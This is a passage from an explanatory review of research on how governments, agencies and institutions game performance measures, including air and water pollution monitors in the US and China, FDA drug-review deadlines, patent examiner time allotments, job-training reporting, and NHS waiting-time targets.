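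Zou also checked for a gap between monitored and unmonitored days in places where nobody had a reason to create one. There was no gap around monitors that sample every day, or around more than 800 monitors of hazardous pollutants that mostly follow the same calendar but are not used to enforce a legal limit. At 490 monitoring sites that closed during the period, haze was 2.1 per cent higher on unmonitored days before the closures, and the difference disappeared afterwards.

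When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others, compared with sites whose monitors stayed open. This suggests that polluters had held back on monitored days without making up for it later. If they had been moving their dirtiest work to the days in between, pollution on those days should have fallen after the closure. The estimates become less precise as Zou adds controls.

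The schedule therefore improved the air slightly but made the improvement look larger than it was. Suppose haze stands at 100 on ordinary days and 98.4 on the one day in six that is monitored. The true six-day average is 99.7, an improvement of 0.3 per cent, but the monitor's average is 98.4, an apparent improvement of 1.6 per cent.

The gap was much wider when a county was in danger of failing. It exceeded 7 per cent when the county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no gap when the air had been clean. If ground-level pollution differed by the same 7 per cent all year, a county could record a passing average of 14.9 when its true average was a failing 15.8.

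This pattern suggests that local governments were involved, because they see last month's results and factories usually don't. The governments' "Action Day" advisories, which warn of bad air and ask people to drive less and save energy, provide more direct evidence. Officials can choose when to issue them. Zou examined 6,232 advisories from 2004 to 2013 and found that officials were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Issuing an advisory is legal and may do some good, since an earlier study found that such warnings reduced traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3 to 3.5 per cent. But officials who cared only about health would have no reason to favour monitored days, which come once every six days.

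The monitoring calendar influenced only about 100 of those advisories, so they can't explain a gap across more than a thousand sites. Factories probably contributed too. Counties with the largest gaps were more likely to have many wood-product manufacturers, which run at roughly 60 per cent of capacity and can choose their busy days more easily than a coal-fired power station. It is unknown whether local officials asked them to hold back, because Zou's evidence of coordination comes from the advisories and nobody observed an official making such a request.

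At sites that sampled every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sampling twice as often may therefore remove most of the problem, although he did find a response to the sampling schedule at those of these sites that were far from any daily monitor.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

A local agency can also leave a high-pollution day out of the record. The EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to 25 per cent of its required samples in each quarter and ignores the missing days when it calculates averages.

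In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge, in an act of political retribution known as Bridgegate. A fine-particle monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around the time of the traffic jams, the longest gap in the decade since it was installed. An EPA investigation attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction. The monitor had stopped on 6 September, three days before the lanes closed, so the traffic itself can't have prompted anyone to switch it off.

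Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, did not resolve that incident but tested whether the same monitor tended to stop whenever officials expected dirty air. As a proxy for those expectations, they used local pollution alerts, which agencies base on their own forecasts. The monitor normally captured data on 88 per cent of days. In the weeks surrounding 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that rate fell by 10 percentage points, and on the alert days it fell by about a third. To check whether this could be chance, they assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4 per cent of the random versions gave a weekly change as large.

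Mu and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. With so many tests, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. They found more small probabilities than chance would produce, applied a standard correction for multiple tests and inspected the patterns by eye. The monitors they flagged clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. Location played no part in the test, so the clustering suggests a cause shared by monitors in the same area, and the agency that runs them is an obvious candidate. Within a state, monitors in counties that were failing a standard were 64 per cent more likely to be flagged.

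EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that the gaps may be innocent, because agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to get them ready for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would still have made the monitors miss the peaks. The gaps therefore matter whatever their cause, but this reply doesn't rule out badly timed maintenance. The higher rate of gaps in failing counties is better evidence of a motive. Bad weather is an unlikely cause, because machine-learning models given detailed weather data could not predict which days would have missing readings.

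Mu and colleagues used readings from other monitors within 20 miles to estimate what the flagged monitors had missed. They estimated that fine particles exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre on 23 per cent of the missing days, and the daily limit of 35 on 2.7 per cent. If these shutdowns were deliberate, the state and local agencies responsible for the monitors must have carried them out, because factories had no control over the equipment.

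### The inspector general's larger and less certain gaps

For its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, compared estimates of fine-particle pollution near 1,187 monitoring sites from 2014 to 2020 on days when the monitors were on with estimates for days when they were off. Estimated pollution was about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were off and about 9 per cent higher when monitors scheduled to run every third day were off. The results for monitors scheduled to run every sixth day were inconclusive.

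The office also tested sites individually and found significantly worse air on offline days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites but only 22 of 609 daily ones. Thirty-one sites that met the annual limit would have failed it if the gap had been taken into account. The EPA had lowered that limit to 9 micrograms in 2024.

These gaps are much larger than those Zou found, but the evidence for them is weaker. Zou found almost no gap at one-in-three-day sites, where the inspector general's office found its largest average gap. The office's national analysis used only whether the monitor was running to explain pollution, and did not adjust for season, weather or differences between places. It included days with wildfire smoke, which the EPA excludes when it judges compliance. The pollution estimates also came from a model that used readings from ground monitors as well as satellites, so they were not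 fully independent of the monitors being examined. The office acknowledged that its statistical choices might make its estimates less accurate.

It also wrote that the results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". The EPA responded that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the office. Earlier EPA work had found some evidence consistent with the findings of Mu and colleagues. In 2022 the agency's air-quality planning office found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors and 36 of 1,536 ozone monitors missed a larger share of high-pollution days than of other days, although the network as a whole showed no such tendency.

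The EPA Office of Inspector General also describes a case in which a company may have acted on its own. In 2017 the Texas environmental regulator gave a company monitor data every five minutes, and a news organisation alleged that the company adjusted its emissions to keep the reading down at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave similar access to a plant owned by the same company, then withdrew it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep readings within the limits. Industry representatives told the EPA that it would not be worthwhile for plants to time their operations around the monitoring schedule. That may be true for most plants, but it doesn't apply to a company that can see the readings almost live.

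The EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 and promised a tool for screening suspicious sites by 30 January 2026. The problem had already shrunk, because the share of fine-particle sites on intermittent schedules fell from 58 per cent in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2023. But hiding the calendar does not stop agencies from switching off their own monitors.

### Upstream and downstream of a Chinese water monitor

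From 2003, China's central government set targets for water quality and used readings from several hundred river stations to help decide which local officials to promote. A station detects only pollution from upstream, so a factory just downstream can discharge waste without affecting its reading.

*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares firms on either side of these stations using a spatial regression discontinuity design. This method assumes that conditions change gradually along a short stretch of river, so an abrupt difference at a station must be related to the station. *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that firms just upstream emitted 57 per cent less pollution than those just downstream and were 24 per cent less productive. The difference appeared only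 from 2003, and only within a few kilometres of a station. Waste from farther upstream becomes too diluted to affect the reading much.

The productivity loss came mainly from upstream firms buying equipment to reduce pollution, so the cleaner water at the station was real. Local officials enforced the rules mostly on the firms whose waste the government measured, as multiple-task theory predicts. Concern for public health would not produce such a sharp break, since the people living just above and just below a station are unlikely to differ much in number or in their need for clean water.

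Dirty firms may have moved downstream after 2003 while cleaner ones stayed upstream. This would match the timing but would not explain why upstream firms invested more in pollution control. The slides *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018) list checks for such sorting and for effects of one group of firms on the other, along with a repeat of the comparison at placebo stations.

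Water pollution did fall during these years. According to the same slides, China's surface-water programme cut emissions of chemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste uses up as it decomposes, by 2.5 per cent a year between 2006 and 2010. *Going Green in China* (Fan, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2020) reports that manufacturers' emissions of major regulated water pollutants, including this one, fell by about 23 per cent over the period. That figure includes reductions from every cause, not just the programme.

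The choice of pollutant created another gap. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues studied the Yangtze and found that officials had little incentive to reduce more harmful pollutants that were not part of the target. Regulation was also stricter in some places than others, which pushed polluting industry towards the upper river, where its waste could harm more people downstream. A national total for the targeted pollutant could fall while either problem got worse.

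### What automatic air monitors revealed

Local officials in China used to report air pollution readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studies the central government's switch to automatic monitors. It uses news reports to identify the day of the switch in 123 cities with 654 stations, according to the American Economic Association. Reported concentrations of PM10, which includes coarser particles than the fine particles discussed so far, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

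Pollution is unlikely to have jumped in each city on the day it changed its equipment, so the old figures were probably too low. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. A difference between the old and new machines could explain higher readings without any earlier dishonesty, and that difference might grow with pollution, but it is harder to see why it would depend on a city's income. Internet searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that the old figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

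Automation makes it harder to alter the record, but a city can still concentrate its efforts around the monitor. Yang, Lin, Wang and Peng put the two possibilities in the subtitle of their 2024 study of technology-aided monitoring, "Better Enforcement or Localized Efforts?" Studies cited by Zou found localized efforts in the United States, where local governments achieved cleaner air near monitors whose readings had exceeded a limit. Such efforts would also fit the satellite estimates of China's pollution hotspots moving away from city centres with monitors. Cleaning only the area around a monitor still helps the people who live there, but it makes the reading a poor measure of the air elsewhere in the city.

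Some officials tampered with the air at the monitor instead, and China's environment ministry reported that spraying was a common tactic. The Xi'an officials who used cotton sometimes took it out when the readings became "too low" and put it back when pollution rose. They wanted readings that were low but believable, so a check only for impossibly clean air would have missed the tampering.

### How cities won over their outside monitors

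The ministry responded by taking the stations away from the cities. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studies what followed. In October 2015 the ministry invited private firms to bid to run almost all the national air monitors. It divided the cities into 12 groups and gave two groups to each of six firms, which took over during the first nine months of 2016. To help protect the firms' independence, the ministry covered the operating costs itself, gave each firm cities in several provinces, and assigned no firm to its home city.

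But the firms could still sell other services to the same cities. Local environment bureaus buy equipment and services for their own monitoring stations, which are generally in industrial zones and less urban areas. Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts between local bureaus and the six firms from 2015 to 2018. For each city, they compared dealings with the firm that ran its national monitors to dealings with the other five, before and after the reform.

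Before the reform, city-firm pairs in the sample signed a contract in 12.5 per cent of quarters. Afterwards, the chance of a contract with the city's own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to other firms, or by 10.4 points without statistical controls. The change came abruptly at the start of 2016. The sample includes only pairs that signed at least one contract during the period, but the result held when Fisman and colleagues added the pairs that never did.

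After a city signed its first contract with its own monitoring firm, pollution readings at the national stations there fell by 3.3 to 5 per cent, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates for the area within ten kilometres of each station did not change significantly. The gap between the ground and satellite figures widened by about as much as the ground readings fell.

The satellite comparison is less decisive than it may seem, because satellite data are noisy and can miss a real improvement of a few per cent. Fisman and colleagues got the same result with a second satellite product. They chose not to use a more detailed dataset because it incorporated readings from the ground monitors. Neither satellite product can show that any particular firm tampered with a monitor.

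The ages of city leaders suggest that hopes of promotion motivated the extra contracts. Party secretaries, the top officials in Chinese cities, are unlikely to be promoted after the age of 57. The extra contracts came from cities whose secretary would be 57 or younger at the National People's Congress of March 2018, when many promotions take place. Cities with older secretaries showed no such effect. If cities gave their monitoring firms extra contracts merely because the firms were convenient to deal with, the secretary's age should make no difference.

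Fisman and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for the contracts. A city might buy from its monitoring firm because it had come to know the firm, but familiarity should grow gradually, and it would not lower ground readings without changing the satellite figures. The city might also want equipment that matched the national stations. However, a ministry contract with one of the six firms listed the equipment allowed at those stations, and none of it came from any of the six.

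The readings didn't rise before the signing, as they should have if the firms had extorted the contracts by reporting high pollution until they got paid. Threatening a Chinese city government would also have been a considerable risk, because it could report the firms to Beijing.

It is not certain how anyone lowered the readings. Because the stations transmitted data automatically, Fisman and colleagues suspect that someone sprayed water near the monitors rather than altering the data. Rain normally lowers the reading, as spraying does, but rain had less effect after a city signed a contract with its monitoring firm. This would make sense if someone was already spraying near the monitor on dry days. The evidence is indirect and doesn't show whether the firm sprayed the water or ignored a city crew that did.

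After a contract, local bureaus also became more likely to penalise air pollution by plants 30 to 45 kilometres from a monitor. The chance of a penalty in a given quarter rose by 1.8 percentage points from a base of about 3 per cent, although this estimate is only weakly significant. The change was 2.2 points lower for plants within 15 kilometres, so their risk of a penalty hardly changed, even though they were larger and dirtier on average. Penalties for water, noise and soil pollution showed no such pattern.

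Some of the improvement under the new system was real. Satellite measures of the worst monthly pollution fell in late 2015, two months before outsourcing began, and then stayed level while the ground readings continued to fall. Fisman and colleagues think that cities may have stopped tampering and reduced actual pollution when the ministry announced the tender. Among cities that started with dirtier air, those that later signed contracts with their own monitoring firms reduced actual fine-particle pollution by about 0.56 micrograms less than the others. An earlier study estimated that China's real-time monitoring reduced pollution by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms in total. By this rough comparison between two studies, collusion deprived those cities of most of the benefit, and possibly more than all of it.

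A city government used public contracts to influence the private firm checking on it. Fisman and colleagues call this capture, although in regulatory capture the private firm influences the government. Auditors have a similar conflict of interest when they want other business from the companies they audit. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who hired and paid auditors.

### Do national regulators behave this way?

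The governments that gamed the monitors in these studies answered to a higher authority. Like a regulated company, a Chinese mayor or an American county has a target to meet and someone above who will act on the result. A national regulator sets the target and decides how carefully to check compliance, so evidence about local governments doesn't automatically apply to national regulators.

The American studies do show that the EPA checked very little of the data. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff selected about 20 data points to review in detail. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that the Bay Area agency would have submitted 446,004 data points for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers. If an area submits too little data to show that it meets a standard, the EPA can call it "unclassifiable", but in practice it treats that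 area like one that passed. Mu and colleagues got the impression from a meeting with EPA officials that federal regulators worry less about cheating by governments than by companies.

This looks more like slack, or a shortage of money, than specification gaming. Daily sampling at the roughly 600 sites that sampled every sixth day would have added $12 million a year to the cost of a $48 million particle network. The EPA has a possible motive for leaving the gaps alone, because falling pollution figures make the national regulator look successful too, but none of these studies tests whether that affected its decisions. The EPA disputed the inspector general's findings but agreed to both of the office's recommendations. The dispute might be a sign of such a motive or simply a reasonable response to a weak regression.

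China's environment ministry had the same interest in good figures, yet it replaced a reporting system that made pollution look lower than it was, and later removed the stations from local control. It did not bar the six firms from doing business with the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues found no public explanation for this, and suggest that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding.

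## Deadlines, quotas and waiting-time targets

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Missed deadlines are easier to notice than bad decisions, which may take years to discover, so staff under pressure have a reason to save time by checking less.

Examiners at the US patent office work under a similar pressure. The office grants legal monopolies and doesn't police firms, but like the FDA it decides whether to approve applications. Job-training agencies and hospitals have also had numerical targets. Because they deliver services and don't regulate, they are only indirect evidence about regulators, but they are still worth studying because researchers can sometimes measure what happened to the people a service was supposed to help.

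### Drug reviews against the clock

Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide nine out of ten applications on time. The FDA has six months from submission to decide on a "priority" drug, one that treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy or improves significantly on existing drugs. It had 12 months for other drugs until 1997, when the limit fell to ten. Missing the targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. An application that was already late could no longer help the agency meet its target, so the agency had less reason to hurry it.

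Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested whether review deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the approval rate in each month of review among drugs still waiting. Before the law, the rate for priority drugs was unusually low in the sixth month. Under the six-month deadline, it was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost 12 times as high as in the eighth. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 under the first deadline and in month 10 under the second, although the fall after month 10 was not statistically significant. Because the peak moved with the deadline, it is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

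The law does not require the FDA to approve anything, so the agency can also meet a deadline by rejecting an application, which returns the work to the company. Finding out whether reviewers approved unsafe drugs because they were rushing requires looking at what happened to the drugs after approval.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported that 14 per cent of drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind the FDA puts on a label.

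The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many itself, and he released his raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

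Those percentages are about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be roughly 10 and 7 per cent, so the result depends on a few dates being correct. The two sides evidently classified approvals differently, since 88 out of 314 is far from a vast majority.

The 2012 study re-examined the question using 337 drugs. It adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the number of earlier drugs for that disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the deadline month or the month before had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety alerts were also more common. But the standard errors imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the size of the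 effect is very uncertain even if the model is right.

The model may be wrong, because doubtful drugs take longer to review, which could make approvals at the deadline look worse than earlier ones even if nobody rushed. But in that case drugs approved after the deadline should look even worse, and the comparison group includes them. Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times, but acknowledge they can't rule out causes they did not measure.

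In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found several clear errors in the 2012 data. After correcting these and adding plausible confounding variables, they found that the link between time pressure and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also contested the 2008 figures, so he was defending his employer, though he probably also knew its records better than an outsider could. There were so few withdrawals and warnings to analyse that small changes to the data or the model could easily change the result. The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA approvals, but whether they made the approved drugs less safe remains in dispute.

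If the FDA's review deadlines did cause harm, it may have been because staff rushed or skipped work at the end of a review that nobody counts. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and encouraged a rush to finish drug labels, which carry the warnings doctors rely on. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than those reviewed earlier, as multiple-task theory would predict. There is weaker evidence that drugs approved right at the deadline were especially likely to miss committee review.

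Congress also wanted faster reviews. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 estimate by Olson that user fees shortened the average review by 34 per cent, beyond the effect of extra resources. Patients gain from getting a good drug sooner, so some increase in safety problems might be worth accepting, and Carpenter and colleagues allow that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. They also quote one of the intended beneficiaries, an AIDS activist who regretted having helped to speed toxic drugs onto the market without rigorous evidence that they worked, though the activist was talking about faster approval in general.

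Few researchers have studied any of this. Forrest and colleagues searched for studies of non-clinical influences on FDA approvals and found only 15 that qualified. Ten of them used speed as a primary outcome, and Carpenter or Olson led eight.

Reviewers may hurry even when nobody has set a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 per cent of approvals came in December, more than twice the 8.3 per cent expected from an even spread. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths.

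Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing". They think regulators rush to meet internal output benchmarks, and they found no explicit quota or reward that would explain the pattern. The timing of companies' applications might cause some of it, but the surges before each country's own holidays suggest that the reviewers' calendar matters. If so, abolishing the statutory deadlines would not stop all the rushing, and a researcher who looked for distortion only where an agency faces a formal penalty would miss some of it.

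### Patent examiners who get less time with each promotion

US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The patent office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts the time allotted to an application by 10 to 15 per cent, and examiners at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements for a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is expected to grant it. Time pressure therefore makes examiners more likely to grant invalid patents.

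*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tested whether this happens, using data on 1.4 million applications. Examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than those at grade 7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), whose author was sceptical of the work. The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

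The comparison between grades could mislead, because senior examiners are also more experienced. A law professor discussing an early version of the paper on the blog Written Description (2014) noted that Lemley and Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more patents, and had some evidence that this was not just because stricter examiners leave. Perhaps examiners learn to recognise a good application, or get tired of arguing with applicants' lawyers.

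Frakes and Wasserman therefore followed the same examiners through a series of promotions, which removes the effect of lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners. It also helps separate time from experience, because someone who has just been promoted is barely more experienced than a month earlier but has noticeably fewer hours for each application. A promotion would not normally cause a sudden rise in hopes of a later job with a patent firm either. After promotions, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. A new grade can also bring more pay and looser supervision, so the design does not isolate the effect of time perfectly, but the fall in scrutiny is what one would expect if examiners were short of time.

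A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean worse decisions, since an examiner with plenty of time may turn down inventions that deserve a patent. It is impossible to tell from the grant rate alone which examiners are right. The conclusion that senior examiners issue invalid patents depends on assuming that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. That assumption seems reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than an independent measure of validity would be.

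It is also unclear whether the examiners have drifted. The patent office chose the time allotments, and an examiner who grants a doubtful patent after 12 hours is doing what the law and the office's schedule require. If the extra patents are mistakes, scarce resources and a badly designed quota are a better explanation than examiners who have stopped caring about good patents.

### Job-training agencies that chose when to count their trainees

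Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the US government paid local agencies to train disadvantaged people for work. It set performance standards and gave awards to agencies that met them, though not to individual staff. An agency's score depended partly on whether its trainees had jobs, which the agency recorded when each trainee formally left the programme. Agencies had some choice over the date of this formal exit, so they could time it to improve their scores.

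Suppose an agency earns an award if 60 per cent of its leavers have jobs. A hundred people have finished their courses, and 55 of them have found work. If the agency keeps ten of the jobless trainees formally enrolled until next year, it can report 55 jobs among 90 leavers, or 61 per cent, and collect the award. If it had no hope of reaching 60 per cent, it would do better to record every jobless trainee as a leaver now, so that they don't lower next year's rate. Neither change in timing helps any trainee find a job.

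Courty and Marschke, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether the strategic reporting was harmless bookkeeping or also took resources, such as staff time, away from training. They concluded that it had a negative effect on the organization's true goal. The agencies were therefore gaming the measure at their clients' expense, a stronger finding than a suspicious pattern of dates.

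Even honestly reported figures would have been a poor guide to success. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that the short-run measures were only weakly related to the programme's long-run impact, and sometimes negatively. Such a measure can fail, for example, by counting a trainee who would have found work without the training as a success.

Agencies could also exploit that weakness by "cream skimming", or choosing applicants who were likely to get jobs with or without help. Heckman and colleagues found that this made the programme only slightly more or less efficient. Their finding suggests that stopping it would have done little to improve the programme while the government was still rewarding the wrong thing, though cream skimming may still have been unfair to the people turned away.

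### English hospitals under "targets and terror"

In the early 2000s the government set targets for the National Health Service (NHS) in England and punished hospitals that missed them. Between 2001 and 2005 it gave every hospital trust, the local body that runs one or more hospitals, a rating of zero to three stars. It publicly named zero-star trusts as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs, while three-star trusts got more autonomy. It also cut the longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a British health-economics research organization.

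In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) argue that governing by targets assumes that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that gaming and measurement errors don't matter. They compare the system with Soviet planning, which succeeded at first and later collapsed. One of their examples of gaming comes from ambulance services, which were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. At some services, the recorded times bunched suspiciously just inside the limit.

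Hospitals could shorten official waits more subtly by delaying when they put a patient on the list, because the official wait for planned treatment began only then. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) describes research by Marques and colleagues on English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. Some of that time may have gone on necessary tests, but patients were still going without treatment. At a hospital for US military veterans in Phoenix, some managers kept a separate, unofficial waiting list to meet their own target.

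After England introduced waiting-time targets, long waits fell relative to those in Scotland, which has a similar health service but did not adopt the targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared changes in the proportion of people on the list who had waited more than six, nine and 12 months. The results varied between published and unpublished data, but both showed the relative fall. Health budgets were growing quickly in both countries, so extra money alone can't explain the difference. Related research on English hospitals found no apparent decline in other aspects of patient care.

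These findings are consistent with those of Marques and colleagues. Propper and colleagues counted people on the official list, so they would have missed any increase in the time hospitals took to add patients to it. Their study also covers the earlier years of the targets, when hospitals were trying to eliminate waits of a year or more. Hospitals might have done so by treating people sooner and then, once the limit fell to a few months, met it partly by delaying when they added patients to the list. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the same target would have been useful at first and misleading afterwards.

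### The four-hour rule in emergency departments

From 2004, English emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the requirement to 95 per cent. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* notes that managers could lose their jobs for poor compliance. The rule was easy to game, since a doctor who had not finished with a patient could meet the target by admitting the patient to a ward. At some hospitals, ambulances queued outside because the four hours had not yet started.

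In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the bunching of departures just before four hours to measure the rule's effects. Without a limit, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one ten-minute interval to the next, so an excess just before four hours and a shortage just after it indicate how many patients the hospital moved along sooner, and by how much. The rule shortened the stays of affected patients by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which looks like the distortion a critic would expect.

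Yet mortality fell by 14 per cent. That figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the limit, so it is less secure than one from a randomized trial. But deaths are a good independent measure here, because a hospital can't easily hide or reclassify them.

Gruber and colleagues tested whether shorter waits saved these lives or whether the extra admissions, which came from gaming the target, did. They compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding, and found that mortality fell most where waits fell most, not where admissions rose most. They acknowledge in VoxEU that this comparison is not causal, but they take it as strong evidence that shorter waits saved the lives.

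Later research supports them. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. Sicker patients may wait longer for unrecorded reasons, but the delay itself is plausibly dangerous. In Australia, which had a similar four-hour rule, reviewers also found evidence linking a time target to fewer deaths in hospital.

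### Why some targets helped

How closely the measure tracks the goal explains much of the difference. A long wait in an emergency department itself endangers the patient, so a manager who shortens it to keep a job will do some good. Whether trainees have a job on the day they leave a programme is much less closely related to what the training added. The speed of drug review falls in between, since patients benefit from a quick review only if the drug is safe and works.

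It also matters who controls the record. A drug company knows when it applied and when it received an answer, so the FDA could hardly make a review look shorter than it was. But hospitals decided when to put a patient on the waiting list, and training agencies decided when to record that a trainee had left. An audit would catch a false entry in either case, but not a true one made at a convenient time. To prevent that, the government would have had to measure waits from an event outside the hospital's control, such as the family doctor's referral.

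Targets are most likely to damage other work when staff have no spare time or money. Patent examiners who lose an hour per application have little choice but to spend less time on the examination. By contrast, the FDA's deadlines came with fees that paid for more reviewers, and English hospitals received their targets while their budgets were rising. A government that imposed the same deadlines during a hiring freeze should expect worse results. Even a well-funded agency may cut corners on work nobody checks, as FDA staff's complaints about labels suggest.

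Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* sorts aspects of health care into three groups by how well they can be measured. A few, such as waiting times, have measures reliable enough to judge performance directly. More, such as mortality, have only what Bevan and Hood call "tin openers", measures that can prompt an inquiry but often raise false alarms or miss real problems. Most of what matters, including the clinical quality of much of health care, has no usable data. So when a hospital reports that it has met a target, outsiders can't tell whether it is doing well or has neglected something else. The same limit applies to the finding that English hospitals cut waits without apparent harm to other care.

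Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* proposes a way to detect gaming without observing it directly. The test compares how closely a performance measure tracks the organization's true goal before and after managers start rewarding the measure. If the relation weakens, as Goodhart's law predicts, staff are probably raising the measure in ways that don't serve the goal. Data from a public-sector organization were consistent with the paper's hypothesis. The test requires a separate measure of the goal and figures from before the reward, which most agencies don't have. A legislature planning a new deadline or quota could provide both by collecting data on the performance measure and the goal for a year or two before attaching any penalty.

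## Budgets, careers and industry influence

Deadlines and quotas come from an agency's overseers, but officials also have aims of their own. They may want to earn more, get a job in the industry they regulate, or stay out of trouble. Any of these aims could pull an agency away from its mandate, even if it had no numerical targets. Researchers have looked for these motives in pay records, CVs, and the decisions officials made before changing jobs.

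### Do officials earn more when their agency grows?

In Niskanen's model, officials want bigger budgets partly because bigger budgets raise their salaries. The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap tested that link for US federal employees in a 1989 article, "Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat", and found that an agency's growth did little for its staff's pay. This is partly because civil service rules put most federal office staff on a common pay scale, so an analyst at a given grade earns about the same whether their agency has grown or shrunk. Growth can still create senior posts, but people from outside the agency can apply for those too.

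The political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion, who edited the collection *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), concluded that agencies usually ask for more money, but found little evidence that the officials who ask gain much personally. This weakens the case for salary as a motive but does not refute Niskanen's model. He also listed power and reputation as motives, and the model predicts overproduction whenever a bureau's head wants a bigger budget, whatever the reason. The requests themselves prove little either way, since public-spirited officials need money too.

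### Two theories of the revolving door

A job in industry can pay much more than a promotion within an agency. After two years, a US patent examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney at a private firm can start at $160,000. The movement of staff between agencies and the industries they regulate is called the revolving door. Economists have two rival hypotheses about how it affects officials still in government.

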